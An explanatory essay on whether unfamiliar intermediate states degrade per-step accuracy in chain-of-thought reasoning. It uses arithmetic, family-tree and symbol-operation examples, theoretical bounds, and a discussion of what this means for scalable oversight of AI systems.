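# Whether Step-Level Distribution Shift in Toy Arithmetic Carries Over to Natural-Language Reasoning Chains

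## What is an unfamiliar intermediate state, and why does it matter for oversight?

Step-level distribution shift occurs when working through a new problem puts a language model in situations unlike those in its training. A language model produces text one short piece, or token, at a time, and generates each one based on the text before it. On a hard question, current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and each step becomes part of the input for what follows. A harder question can lead to intermediate results unlike any in the training data, and the model may then fail at a step that looks no harder than steps it usually gets right. Researchers can show this cleanly in toy arithmetic, where larger numbers produce larger partial results. It is less clear whether the same thing happens in mathematical proofs, questions that draw on several documents, or the long working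 sessions of software agents. This matters for AI safety because one plan for supervising very capable systems has people check easy steps and assumes that hard tasks consist entirely of such steps.

### States, steps and a family tree

A model that helps people trace their ancestors might be trained on questions such as "Who was Ruth's grandmother on her mother's side?", each with a worked answer: find Ruth's birth certificate, read her mother's name, find the mother's certificate, and read the grandmother's name. The worked answer is a chain of thought, meaning the intermediate steps a language model writes before its final answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave the term its present use in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, where they got models to write such chains by placing a few worked examples in the prompt.

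A state is everything the model conditions on when it takes its next step: the problem, the steps so far and any tool output, such as the text of a certificate it has looked up. A step is one move from a state to the next, which here means reading one record and naming one mother.

Where a step ends is a matter of convention. *Think Less, Locally* (2026), a paper on shortening the chains of current reasoning models, splits them at paragraph breaks, so a step may set a subgoal, carry out a computation, check an earlier result or draw a conclusion. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) treat a fixed-size block of tokens as a step. Each new block is appended to the old state, and an equally long stretch is dropped from the beginning. The choice affects any measurement of per-step accuracy, the chance that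 a single step is correct given the state before it, because a paragraph has more room for error than a line.

A model might be asked for Ruth's ancestor seven generations back when no training question went further than two. Answering correctly would be an example of length generalization, which means solving problems that need more steps or longer inputs than any in training. *A Theory for Length Generalization in Learning to Reason* (Xiao and Liu, 2024) starts from models' common failure to do this.

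Easy-to-hard generalization means doing well on hard problems after training only on easy ones. Whether this is the same thing depends on how "hard" is defined. *DART* (2026), a paper on teaching neural networks algorithms, ranks problems by the length of their shortest solution, so a big maze is harder than a small one. Under that definition, the two terms mean nearly the same thing. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) uses seven measures of hardness. The number of reasoning steps is only one of them, and others include school grade, expert rating and question length. A problem can be hard even if it takes only one step, such as identifying a father from a half-burned register.

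A longer chain does not always pass through less familiar states. Listing all of Ruth's living cousins might take forty steps, each using a modern certificate. The seven-generation question takes only seven steps, but by the sixth the records probably predate 1837, when civil registration began in England. The model then has to read a mother's name from a handwritten baptism entry in a parish register, which it has never had to do before.

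### Why steps help, and on what condition

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, explain the benefit of intermediate steps by the way training text clusters. Their everyday example is the question "What is the climate of France's capital?" Encyclopedia pages on countries name the capital, and pages on cities describe the climate, but a page on France is unlikely to describe the weather in Paris. A model that first writes down "Paris" replaces one inference it has rarely seen with two that it has seen often. In symbols, with A for the country, B for the capital and C for the climate:

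P(C|A) = Σ_B P(C|B) P(B|A)

The equation holds when A gives no information about C beyond what B already gives. Prystawski and colleagues prove that, for a simple chain of variables where training shows only neighbouring pairs, estimating the last variable through the intermediate ones is less biased than estimating it directly. The direct estimate has no data to draw on, so it assigns every value equal probability.

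The same reasoning suggests that the family-tree model doesn't need training on seven-generation questions, as long as it is good at reading a record and naming a mother. But P(C|B) has to be accurate at the particular B the chain reaches, and the equation doesn't guarantee that. A model that solves a problem in steps therefore needs to be familiar with the intermediate states instead of the whole problem.

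Xiao and Liu give the condition its strictest form. They treat a single reasoning step as a function with its own set of possible inputs and ask when training examples guarantee that a learner has the function right. They do so only if the set is finite and the examples cover all of it. If any inputs are left out, some function fits every training example and is wrong on every omitted input (unless the step gives the same output for everything). This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't estimate how many unseen inputs a trained network will get right. In practice, trained networks handle a great many. Since the examples alone don't determine the right outputs for new inputs, this success must also depend on something else, such as the network's design or its broad earlier training.

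An intermediate state is unfamiliar, in the sense used here, when it differs from the training states in a way that affects whether the model gets the step right. New wording alone doesn't make a state unfamiliar, since in ordinary language almost no state longer than a few lines recurs word for word. Ruth's name, for example, is new to the model but does no harm. Liang and colleagues propose a measure based on a similar idea. For each step, they compare the training distribution with the distribution on the target task and take the largest gap in average error that any predictor of the given type would show between the two, so a difference that doesn't affect any such predictor counts as zero.

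They also distinguish step-level shift from a case that is easily confused with it. Suppose a model has learned to translate English into French and French into German, and is then asked to translate English into German. The combination is new, but both steps are familiar. In their upper bound on the error of the whole chain, an unfamiliar combination adds no term, while each shifted step adds its gap. Because this is an upper bound, and the gap is a maximum over all predictors, a large value means only that the chain could fail.

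### Shift from the task and shift from the model's own errors

Anyone who traces Ruth's line without a mistake will reach the parish register. This is shift from the task, which is step-level shift that would occur even in an error-free solution, because harder problems pass through different states.

Suppose instead that at the third step the model finds two girls called Mary Hughes in the same district and picks the wrong one. Every later step then relies on a false claim, and the records may soon contradict each other, for example by making a mother younger than her child. Here the shift comes from the model's own error, because a correct solution would never reach such a state and training chains that were all correct would contain none.

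Research on text generation has long discussed this problem under the name exposure bias. In standard training, called teacher forcing, the model receives the correct text so far and learns to predict the next token. In use, it receives its own text instead, and *Generalization in Generation* (2019) describes the worry that it has had no chance to learn to handle its own predictions. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) explains that one wrong token moves the next context away from the correct contexts seen in training, which makes another error more likely, and so on. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) adds that training on expert solutions implicitly signals that all earlier steps were right and gives the model no practice in recovering from mistakes. Reinforcement learning should reduce this problem, since the model writes its own chains during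 training, mistakes included, and is rewarded for good ones.

Not every mistake produces an unfamiliar state. The wrong Mary Hughes may have an ordinary birth certificate, in which case the model reads each later record correctly but still names the wrong ancestor.

A short calculation shows how the two sources of shift relate. Write p_i for the chance that step i is right given that all the steps before it were right. The chance of a chain of n steps with no mistake is then

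p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n

and every factor refers to a state on the correct path. Shift from the model's own errors can therefore never cause the first mistake in a chain. What it governs is the aftermath, whether the model notices and recovers or goes further astray. The bound of Liang and colleagues rests on this first-error reasoning. It adds up errors over states on the correct path, which they call oracle states, and they note that it provides no distributional guarantee about the drift of the model's own output.

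These problems also need different remedies. Training on parish registers would help with the sixth step but do little for a model that cannot detect when it has followed the wrong family. Supplying correct earlier steps can separate the problems, because it removes the shift caused by the model's mistakes and leaves the shift caused by the task. Counting wrong final answers when the model generates every step itself cannot separate them. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) applies the same logic to ordinary text. If a model writes badly because it reads its own output, it should write much better when given human-written text to continue.

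### The oversight argument

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* describes scalable oversight as the problem of designing oversight that scales with the intelligence of the systems it supervises. On hard tasks, the overseers' labels are expensive and sometimes wrong, and if the errors are systematic, training rewards the model for reproducing them. Hase and colleagues point out that even PhD holders and students can miss as many as 40 percent of sufficiently specialised physics questions with objective answers. One response is to train only on easy tasks, where people can be confident of the labels.

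Several proposals explain how that might be enough. In *The spectrum* (2022), Ought, a research organisation that worked on AI for reasoning, recommends reducing long tasks to short ones that make sense on their own, so that people can demonstrate them and give feedback. It calls this factored cognition. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* argues for labelling each step of a solution because this directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) assume good human labels on easy problems, use them to train a process reward model (a model that judges whether each step of a solution is correct), and then use that model to score attempts at hard problems. They expect the judge to carry over better than the solver because evaluating a solution is easier than producing one.

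Set out as premises, the shared argument runs:

1. People can label easy steps reliably.
2. Hard tasks consist of such steps.
3. A model or checker trained on those labels will handle such steps wherever they occur.
4. Therefore supervising easy steps is enough to oversee hard tasks.

Step-level shift does not affect premise 1, which is in doubt for a different reason. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect that some subtasks of safety research will remain matters of judgement on which experts disagree, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another.

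The word "such" in Premise 2 is ambiguous. It could mean steps that a person could label if asked, which would include most baptism entries, since a patient amateur can read them. It could also mean steps like the ones people did label. The argument depends on this stricter reading, but the premise is then false, because the easy questions never led to a parish register.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) describe iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A person splits a question into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the model learns from the combined result. For this to work, they write, the designer must ensure that the training questions cover every subquestion that comes up along the way. They could choose a suitable range of questions by hand for their own toy tasks. Their example of a realistic task is comparing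 two plans for a city's public transport, which splits into usefulness, cost and risk, and then into particular routes, groups of passengers and maintenance bills. It is hard to see how a designer would list all of those subquestions beforehand.

Premise 3 is that accuracy depends on the kind of step and hardly at all on the state in which it occurs. Shift from the task contradicts this for the solver. A checker is more exposed to unfamiliar states because it has to judge chains that contain mistakes, so it encounters states produced by the solver's errors as well as by harder problems. It also reads the same state as the solver, so if both learned from easy questions, the checker may also be unreliable on the register that the solver misreads.

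How serious this is depends on whether people can still label the unfamiliar steps. Bowkis and colleagues worry less about the shift from training to deployment than about whether the easy training task is a good stand-in for the hard one, partly because developers can keep training on data from deployment. That further training would work for parish registers, where someone could label a few hundred entries and probably close the gap. It would not work for a step that is absent from the training data and that labellers can't judge, and premise 2 then fails on either reading.

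### What would count as carry-over

The effect known from arithmetic carries over to another domain if per-step accuracy falls on correct prefixes of harder problems because their states are unfamiliar. (A prefix is the problem together with the steps so far.)

The criterion refers to single steps because final accuracy falls as chains get longer, even without distribution shift. If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it completes ten steps without a mistake about 90 percent of the time and a hundred steps about 37 percent of the time. The criterion refers to correct prefixes to exclude the effects of the model's earlier mistakes.

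It is hardest to show that accuracy falls because a state is unfamiliar. The baptism entry at Ruth's sixth step is unfamiliar, but it also contains less information than a certificate, since such entries usually omit the mother's maiden name, and it comes after a longer stretch of text. Any of these could lower accuracy. To isolate unfamiliarity, an experimenter would have to compare equally informative records at the same depth in the chain, or add baptism registers to the training data, hold everything else fixed and see whether accuracy recovers. This is feasible in toy arithmetic, because the experimenter built the training set and knows which states it contains. For a model trained on a large part of the web, outsiders cannot list the training states and usually have to rely on indirect signs of what is rare. Evidence against carry-over is easier to get. If accuracy on correct prefixes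 stays level as the problems get harder, shift from the task does not cause the model's failures there, however steeply its final scores drop.

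## How do large numbers make arithmetic steps unfamiliar?

Arithmetic is a good place to look for unfamiliar states because we can count the possible cases at each step and work out when a longer problem adds a new one. Multiplying two numbers column by column produces new cases as the numbers get longer, but adding them column by column never does, however long they are.

### Column addition

To add 4,786 and 2,559, a person starts on the right with 6 + 9 = 15, writes 5 and carries 1. The next column is 8 + 5 + 1 = 14, so they write 4 and carry 1, and continuing this way gives 7,345. Each step depends on two digits and a carry, which is always 0 or 1 because a column adds up to at most 9 + 9 + 1 = 19. That makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible cases, and each step in adding two hundred-digit numbers is one of them.

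Writing longer numbers on a single line puts the digits to be added farther apart. In 4786+2559, the two units digits are five characters apart, while for 20-digit numbers they are 21 apart. To isolate this difficulty, Xiao and Liu trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to add numbers below 10^8 one column at a time. With the problem on one line, the models failed on longer numbers. When Xiao and Liu added a second line with marks under the next two digits to add and under the place for the result, accuracy was 100 percent even at 20 digits. The column rule was the same in both versions, so the models' difficulty was in picking out the digits.

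Much larger models make a similar mistake. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models of 2025 on adding two numbers of equal length, from 1 to 100 digits, and writing just the answer. Accuracy dropped well below 100 percent on long numbers for every model except one that could run code. Most errors were of two kinds. In a misalignment, the answer begins like the sum of the two numbers with one shifted sideways. In a close carry error, the model carries from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. Together these account for 87.9 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9 percent of GPT-5's and 92.4 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. GPT-5 mostly made misalignment errors, and it did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which fits the way its tokenizer splits numbers into three-digit tokens.

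Errors at close carries looked largely independent of one another and equally likely at each one. Long sums then fail more often simply because they contain more close carries.

The count of 200 assumes that each carry is available when the next column needs it. A model that gives the sum directly has to track the carries internally, and a long run of them can be new to it. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (2016) reports that a network designed to learn algorithms, after training on 20-digit numbers, could usually handle a carry that travelled 20 places but not one that travelled 30. No 20-digit problem can contain the longer run, so this is a fairly direct case of an unfamiliar state. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) also reports that almost all failures on 20-digit sums, which were longer than the training problems, involved at least three carries,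 two of them in a row.

States that are rare in training reduce accuracy less than states that never appear. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) describes small models trained on random sums of two, three or four numbers up to 999 and tested on sums where every column carries as much as it can. The models were still generally accurate, but they became less accurate as they had more numbers to add.

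### Long multiplication

Multiplication can also proceed by columns. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0, and call them a_i and b_j. Column c then collects every product of two digits whose positions add up to c, as *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a study of a small multiplication network, sets out:

S_c = Σ a_i b_j, over all i and j with i + j = c

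Each column's total is the sum of its digit products plus the carry from the column to the right. The last digit of the total goes into the answer and the rest carries over. For 99 × 99, the units column gives 81, so the answer gets a 1 and 8 carries over. The tens column gives 81 + 81 + 8 = 170, so the answer gets a 0 and 17 carries over. The last column gives 81 + 17 = 98, and the answer is 9,801.

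When both factors have n digits, the middle column contains n products of at most 81 each. Its total before adding the incoming carry can reach 81n, which is 405 for five digits and 810 for ten. The largest carry out of the column is 9n − 1, or 44 for five digits and 89 for ten. A model trained on five-digit factors has therefore never seen a step that splits a total of 700 into a digit and a carry of 70.

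Such totals are extreme, but typical totals also increase. The middle column averages about 106 for two random five-digit numbers and about 207 for two random ten-digit numbers. A typical ten-digit problem therefore produces totals that were uncommon in five-digit training, and some ten-digit problems produce totals that could not occur there.

This growth comes from the column method, not from multiplication itself. The usual school method multiplies one number by each digit of the other, which gives one row per digit. Each step takes two digits and a carry of at most 8 (because 9 × 9 + 8 = 89), so there are at most 10 × 10 × 9 = 900 cases, however long the numbers are. Adding all the rows at once brings back large column sums, but adding them two at a time needs only the 200 cases of ordinary addition.

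### Unfamiliar states and oversized steps

A language model computes each token in one forward pass through a fixed number of layers, so a step can also fail because it needs more computation than one pass allows. Such a step fails even on problems of the size used in training, and more layers or smaller steps should help. An unfamiliar state causes failures only on problems outside the training range, and adding examples of those problems to the training data should help.

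By this test, much of the difficulty with multiplication comes from oversized steps. In *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models to write products directly and tested them on new random problems of the same length. A one-layer model was 85.3 percent accurate when multiplying five-digit numbers by a single digit, but scored zero when both numbers had five digits. It still got the units digit right every time, but the middle digits, where the most partial products overlap, were right only about 10 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Among models that wrote the answer backwards, accuracy was zero with one layer, 33.6 percent with two and 97.4 percent with four. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) also compares models at a fixed length, using products of two four-digit numbers. Standard training gave less than 1 percent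 accuracy, while training on data that included the intermediate calculations gave 100 percent.

Carry potential is a way of describing what a single pass has to work out. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model wrote its answers from the left, so at each digit it had to anticipate the carry from columns it had not yet reached. Carry potential puts the contribution of those columns into one number:

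Φ = r_1/10 + r_2/100 + r_3/1000 + …

Here r_1 is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r_2 the sum in the column after that, and so on. The true carry is Φ rounded down. If there are only two columns to the right and each adds up to 9, Φ is 0.99 and nothing carries. If the farther one adds up to 10 instead, Φ is 1.00 and the carry is 1.

Errors were most common where Φ was close to a whole number and rarest about halfway between, as one would expect if the model estimated Φ with a small random error and then rounded down. Wen and colleagues put the standard deviation of that error at about 0.05, and the resulting curve accounted for 80 percent of the variation in error rates. They also trained simple classifiers to read the column sum and the carry from the network's internal activity. Combining the two readings gave the right digit 86.7 percent of the time. Using the true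 carry raised this to 96.0 percent, while using the true column sum raised it only to 90.5 percent, so the carry was the larger source of error. But in a sum of three numbers the carry can only be 0, 1 or 2, however long the numbers are. The experiment shows a limit on precision within one pass and gives no evidence of unfamiliar states.

In multiplication the range of carry potential does grow, from below 3 in a sum of three numbers to 17 in 99 × 99. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, had five small open models fill in the answers to 16,991 products directly, from one digit times one digit up to three digits times four. The curve from addition predicted Qwen3.5-2B's error rates on products of two-digit numbers worse than a flat line would (R² = −1.74). When that model got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit still had the correct parity (odd or even) 92.7 percent of the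 time, against about 44 percent by chance. In the two highest columns, most errors were off by one. Models from outside the Qwen family did not show the parity pattern.

In Bolton and colleagues' study, accuracy generally fell as more columns produced carries. Unfamiliarity with large carries could explain this, but the study did not compare carries seen in training with unseen ones. More carries also mean more work, and the models wrote no steps, so they had to do all of it at once. The better-supported explanation is therefore that this single step was too large, though unfamiliarity may also have contributed.

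In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, Kasliwal (2026) had models write out their steps. The models had six layers and about 10.6 million non-embedding parameters. To multiply two numbers, they had to split both by place value, multiply each part of one by each part of the other, and add all the products in one line. For 983 × 43, one model got all six products right, from 900 × 40 = 36,000 down to 3 × 3 = 9, but gave their sum as 43,992 instead of 42,269. The format can require adding as many as nine terms at once. From a qualitative reading of such traces, Kasliwal concludes that this is too much for one pass through six layers.

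That is plausible, because the training solutions ended with the same kind of line, so its form was familiar. Kasliwal suggests adding the terms in pairs instead (36,000 + 2,700 = 38,700, then 38,700 + 3,200 = 41,900) but did not test this. It might not be enough, because these additions involve five-digit numbers, and the same model, whose addition exercises stopped at 999, got none of 486 four-digit additions right. Splitting an oversized step could therefore produce other unfamiliar steps unless the training data covered them too. The four-digit result is itself ambiguous, since the software that prepared the text kept many three-digit numbers whole and split four-digit numbers irregularly.

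### The error classes of *Faith and Fate*

An influential earlier study tried to locate errors within the written work. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, drew each multiplication as a graph whose nodes are intermediate values, with arrows running to each value from the ones used to compute it. They compared the graph of a model's work with the correct graph and sorted the nodes into four classes:

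- A fully correct node has the right value, and so does everything that leads to it, with every calculation done properly.
- A local error is a wrong calculation from correct inputs.
- A propagation error is a proper calculation from at least one wrong input.
- A restoration error is a right value that came from a wrong calculation.

Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on worked solutions. It was nearly perfect on problem sizes like those in its training and failed on problems with wider or deeper computation graphs. Both the fine-tuned model and GPT-4 prompted with a few examples got almost all the early nodes fully correct, but the share of fully correct nodes fell towards zero deeper in the graph. Propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones. The team took this to mean that the models could carry out single steps but could not combine them into a whole solution.

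The counts don't establish that. One early mistake can turn many later nodes into propagation errors even if the model does every later calculation correctly. To detect step-level shift, one would compare local error rates in large and small problems, using only nodes with correct inputs. Dziri and colleagues instead reported each class of node as a share of all nodes at a given depth. As wrong inputs spread, fewer nodes can have a local error, so the share of local errors can stay low even as the steps themselves get worse.

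They also found that when a model answered correctly, the calculations in its work had appeared in the training data more often than when it answered wrongly. This is a correlation, and they matched the entire history behind each node, whereas a single step may need only two digits and a carry. A model can also reach a correct final answer despite errors in its steps. Of the correct answers to four-digit by two-digit products, a size absent from training, 82.3 percent came with at least one error in the written work. They suspected that the models had memorised many of these products.

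### Rewriting the steps

How a calculation is written out can make it easy or hard for a model. The leading digit of an answer normally comes first, although it may depend on a carry from the far end. Reversing the answer puts the units digit first, so each new digit can build on those already written. Padding the numbers with zeros to a common length keeps every digit in a predictable place. Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, tried both on a small model that wrote products without any intermediate steps. On pairs of five-digit numbers, it scored 1 percent with the ordinary format, 2 percent with reversed answers, 59 percent with padding and 100 percent with both. The training set included five-digit pairs, so the new format helped by making the steps smaller and the digits easier to find, rather than by making up for lengths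 missing from training.

Shen and colleagues tested longer numbers in addition. They trained models on worked sums of up to ten digits in three formats. The basic format lists the column sums in order. The second puts random spaces between characters so that the model cannot rely on fixed positions. After each column, the recursive format copies out the digits still to be added and the answer so far.

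| Format | 10 digits | 11 digits | 12 digits | 13 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random spaces | 100% | 99% | 9% | 0% |
| Recursive | 100% | 100% | 96% | 55% |

With the basic format, the model left out digits and stopped after ten columns. The recursive format turns an unfamiliar state back into a familiar one because, once the model finishes the first column of an 11-digit sum, the part it has just copied out is a ten-digit sum like those in training. This format helped only when the model had already been trained on ordinary text, and accuracy still fell at 13 digits.

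Position markers and smaller steps can help more when combined. Xiao and Liu first taught a model to multiply by repeated addition on a single line. At each step, it had to check whether it had written enough copies of the first number to match the second, and it failed on longer numbers. They then spread the problem over eight lines, with markers for the two digits to multiply next, the ends of each number and the place for the result. Each step multiplied one pair of digits and added the product to a running answer. After training on factors below 10^6, the model was 100 percent accurate on factors up to 10^11.

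Smaller steps also helped with division. Kasliwal first had the model guess large parts of the quotient, then switched to a format that finds one digit at a time. Accuracy on a small development test rose from 4 to 56 percent. On a larger test, the model solved 86.7 percent of problems with one-digit divisors but only 9.4 percent of those with two-digit divisors. Each digit of the quotient is harder to find with a two-digit divisor, so the steps may still have been too big.

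All these repairs depend on features of arithmetic. It uses only ten digits and a few signs, so a designer can list every input to a small step and put them all in the training data. Its rules are exact, so splitting 84 × 32 into four smaller products cannot change the answer, and a program can generate as many correct worked examples as needed. The written state can also be complete, since two digits and a carry are everything needed for the next column, and a format can point to them and let the model ignore the rest. By contrast, the meaning of a clause in a contract may depend on a definition forty pages earlier or on an unwritten custom.

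## When do the steps of a longer chain stay familiar?

Column addition keeps working on longer numbers because every column is one of 200 cases and a marker can point to the next column. Xiao and Liu generalise from examples like this, proving that a learner can go from short problems to problems of any length if each step has finitely many possible inputs, the learner solves the problem recursively, and the written text always shows which symbols the next step needs. Ordinary reasoning seldom meets all these conditions exactly, so the accuracy a chain loses when they hold only roughly also matters.

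### Conditions for solving problems of any length

Arithmetic modulo 7 meets all the conditions. Only remainders after division by 7 count, so 5 × 4 gives 6 instead of 20, and every intermediate result is a digit from 0 to 6 however long the expression is. In ordinary arithmetic, intermediate results could be any size. The solver works recursively. It replaces (3 + 2) × 1 with 5 × 1 and then with 5, so each step leaves a shorter problem of the same kind. Xiao and Liu trained a transformer on expressions of fewer than 20 symbols, and it was 100 percent accurate on expressions of up to 99 symbols.

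A learner that has the right output for every possible input to a step, and always picks the right inputs, can follow a chain of any length without making a mistake. This doesn't hold for a learner that is only nearly perfect, because even rare mistakes add up over a long enough chain.

Xiao and Liu describe when a learner can pick the right inputs using R, the greatest distance, in symbols, between two inputs to the same step in any problem. In arithmetic modulo 7, R is 4, because the widest possible next operation, such as (3+2), has brackets 4 symbols apart. If R is finite, a window of 4R + 1 symbols (here 17) is enough to tell whether the middle symbol belongs to the next step. Xiao and Liu (2023), in *Conditions for Length Generalization in Learning Reasoning Skills*, had required a finite R. This requirement excludes addition written on a single line, where the two units digits move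 farther apart as the numbers grow.

Their later condition, (n,r)-consistency, allows inputs that lie far apart. The learner looks at n windows of r symbols each, and two things must hold:

- In every problem, n such windows can cover all the inputs to a next step.
- The contents of the windows always settle whether the symbols in their middles belong to the next step.

In single-line addition, the digits within a short window don't determine which digits to use next. Suppose a learner has added the units of 123 + 567, written 0 and carried 1. It should now use the 2 and the 6, the middle digits of 123 and 567. After the same first step in 12342 + 45678, the strings 123 and 567 appear again, but the learner now needs the 4 and the 7. Longer windows don't help, because a still longer number can contain the same long strings. Marks under the next two digits remove the ambiguity, which would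 explain why they helped so much with long sums.

Xiao and Liu extend their worst-case result about omitted inputs to steps with infinitely many possible inputs. For any finite training set, some function fits all the examples but is wrong on as many other inputs as one likes. For example, a function could add columns correctly up to the largest total seen in training and answer 7 for every larger total. Failure is possible but not inevitable, because the correct function fits the examples equally well and a network may learn that one instead. What Xiao and Liu call an impossibility result therefore rules out a guarantee based on the examples alone.

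Their experiments suggest that whether a step has finitely many possible inputs matters less than the theorems imply. The guarantee requires training on every possible input to a step. By their count, the eight-line multiplication format has 19^216 of these, or about 10^276, so the training set can have covered almost none of them. The model still worked on much longer numbers, so it must have learned to ignore most of what its windows contained, which the theorem doesn't predict. In an arctangent task, where the input space is infinite, the training points lay in a ring between 1/2 and 2 units from the origin, and accuracy fell as the test ring widened to between 1/10 and 10 units. But the training ring also contains infinitely many points, so accuracy more likely fell because the new points were unlike the training points.

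Correct examples of a simple step can also fail to teach it. Yin, Banerjee and Singh (2025), in *Data Shifts Hurt CoT*, studied parity problems, in which the input is a row of +1s and −1s and the answer is the product of the numbers at k secret positions. A chain of thought multiplies the secret numbers in pairs, then multiplies the results in pairs, and so on. If the secret numbers tend to agree with each other in the training data, they are easy to spot, and Yin and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can then learn to give the answer directly. By contrast, they prove that when the model trains on chains, training goes worse the more the secret numbers agree, and at the extreme it cannot succeed. At that extreme, all the secret numbers agree, so the training chains never multiply two numbers that differ. Every written step is therefore +1, and a model that always writes +1 fits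 the data perfectly.

### Bounds for imperfect steps

Liang and colleagues ask how much risk builds up when the steps are good but not perfect. Their loss for a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, up to a cap. For a chain of T steps they prove that

R(chain) ≤ (Bk / log 2) × (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_T)

where

- R(chain) is the average loss on the final answer when the model writes every step itself;
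- R_i is the average loss on step i when all the steps before it are correct;
- k is the number of tokens in a step;
- B is the cap on the loss, and log is the natural logarithm.

The factor in front of the sum comes from a short calculation. A model that always writes its most likely token gets a token wrong only if it gives the correct one a probability of 1/2 or less, which means a loss of at least log 2 on that token. The average loss over the step's k tokens is then at least (log 2)/k, so the chance of a first mistake at step i is at most k × R_i / log 2. Adding up these chances and counting the full loss B for any mistake gives the bound. The factor does not depend on T, but the sum can still grow with every step. Liang and colleagues show that this growth is sometimes real by constructing a task in which one mistake permanently changes the state and always makes the answer wrong.

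If the training states differ from the test states, the bound gains a term for each step. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training examples,

R(chain) ≤ (Bk / log 2) × [ Σ R̂_i + 2TC + 3B √(2T log(4/δ) / n) + Σ disc(D_i, Q_i) ]

Both sums run over the T steps. The new symbols are:

- D_i, the distribution of states and correct next steps at step i of error-free solutions to the test problems;
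- Q_i, the training distribution for step i;
- R̂_i, the average loss on n training examples from Q_i;
- C, the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well predictors of the given type can fit random noise on the pooled training examples;
- disc(D_i, Q_i), the discrepancy, which is the largest difference in average loss between D_i and Q_i for any predictor of that type.

The two middle terms reflect limited data. They shrink as n rises, and they grow only with the square root of T because one predictor handles all the steps and learns from all the examples. More examples from Q_i do not reduce the discrepancies.

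The bound also assumes n examples for each of the T steps. A training set of three-step chains has no examples from the ninth step of a nine-step problem, so steps from shorter chains have to stand in for them, and the discrepancy accounts for this substitution. For a large network, the discrepancy is hard to determine. If the predictors of the given type include functions like the one that outputs 7 for every new total, it can be close to its maximum as soon as the test states lie outside the training set. The bound is then still true but almost uninformative about the network that training produced, and learning more would require measuring that network's steps.

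The bound applies to chains that the model writes itself, but only by assuming the worst after the first mistake. It therefore gives no guarantee about the distribution of states that those chains reach. Liang and colleagues' theory also covers only supervised training, not reinforcement learning.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, examine what happens after a mistake. They treat a chain as a series of questions, each built from the earlier questions and answers. For 7 × 26, the questions are 7 × 2, 10 × 14, 7 × 6 and 140 + 42. They split the risk into two parts. Oracle-trajectory risk is the model's expected loss on the last question when a correct chain leads up to it. Trajectory-mismatch risk is the expected difference between the model's answer to that question and its answer to the last question of its own chain. If the model answers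 7 × 2 with 15, its next question is 10 × 15, and even with every other step correct it gets 192 instead of 182, so an error of 1 in the first step becomes an error of 10 in the final answer.

This split is similar but not identical to the distinction between shift from the task and shift from the model's own errors. Oracle-trajectory risk concerns only the last question, so a mistake at step three counts towards the mismatch even if the task caused it by presenting an unfamiliar state.

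How fast the mismatch grows depends on how sensitive the process is to small differences. Let a be the largest factor by which answering can magnify a difference between two questions, and b the largest factor by which forming the next question can magnify differences in what came before. If b is at most 1 or a is at least 1, errors stay bounded when the product ab is below 1, add up when it equals 1, and grow exponentially when it is above 1. For a chain of 11 steps, the amplification factor that Zhang and colleagues derive is about 2 when ab is 1/2, 10 when ab is 1, and 1,023 when ab is 2. If a is below 1 and b is above 1, errors can grow exponentially even when ab is small. Without any limit on sensitivity, the mismatch can be as large as the loss function allows, even for a model that is almost right on every question. Language often has no such limit, since dropping the word "not" from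 one line can reverse everything that follows.

### A test on chains of symbol operations

Liang and colleagues tested their theory on a synthetic benchmark called Atom-Task. Each problem gives a sequence of Greek letters and a list of operations to carry out in order: reverse the sequence, swap each letter for its partner, double every letter, remove adjacent repeats, or move the first letter to the end. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 steps, presented as one-step problems, three-step chains, or a mixture of three- and five-step chains. At each step, the model writes the remaining operations, the current sequence and the result.

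The table gives the accuracy on longer problems. The figures in brackets are implied per-step accuracies, calculated as the T-th root of the accuracy on T steps, and are not from Liang and colleagues. The calculation assumes that all steps are equally hard and that any mistake makes the final answer wrong.

| Training data | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step problems | 91.8% (97.2%) | 63.1% (91.2%) | 36.3% (86.5%) | 22.3% (84.6%) |
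| Three-step chains | 99.3% (99.8%) | 95.7% (99.1%) | 88.9% (98.3%) | 79.3% (97.5%) |
| Three- and five-step chains | 100% (100%) | 97.9% (99.6%) | 94.0% (99.1%) | 90.4% (98.9%) |

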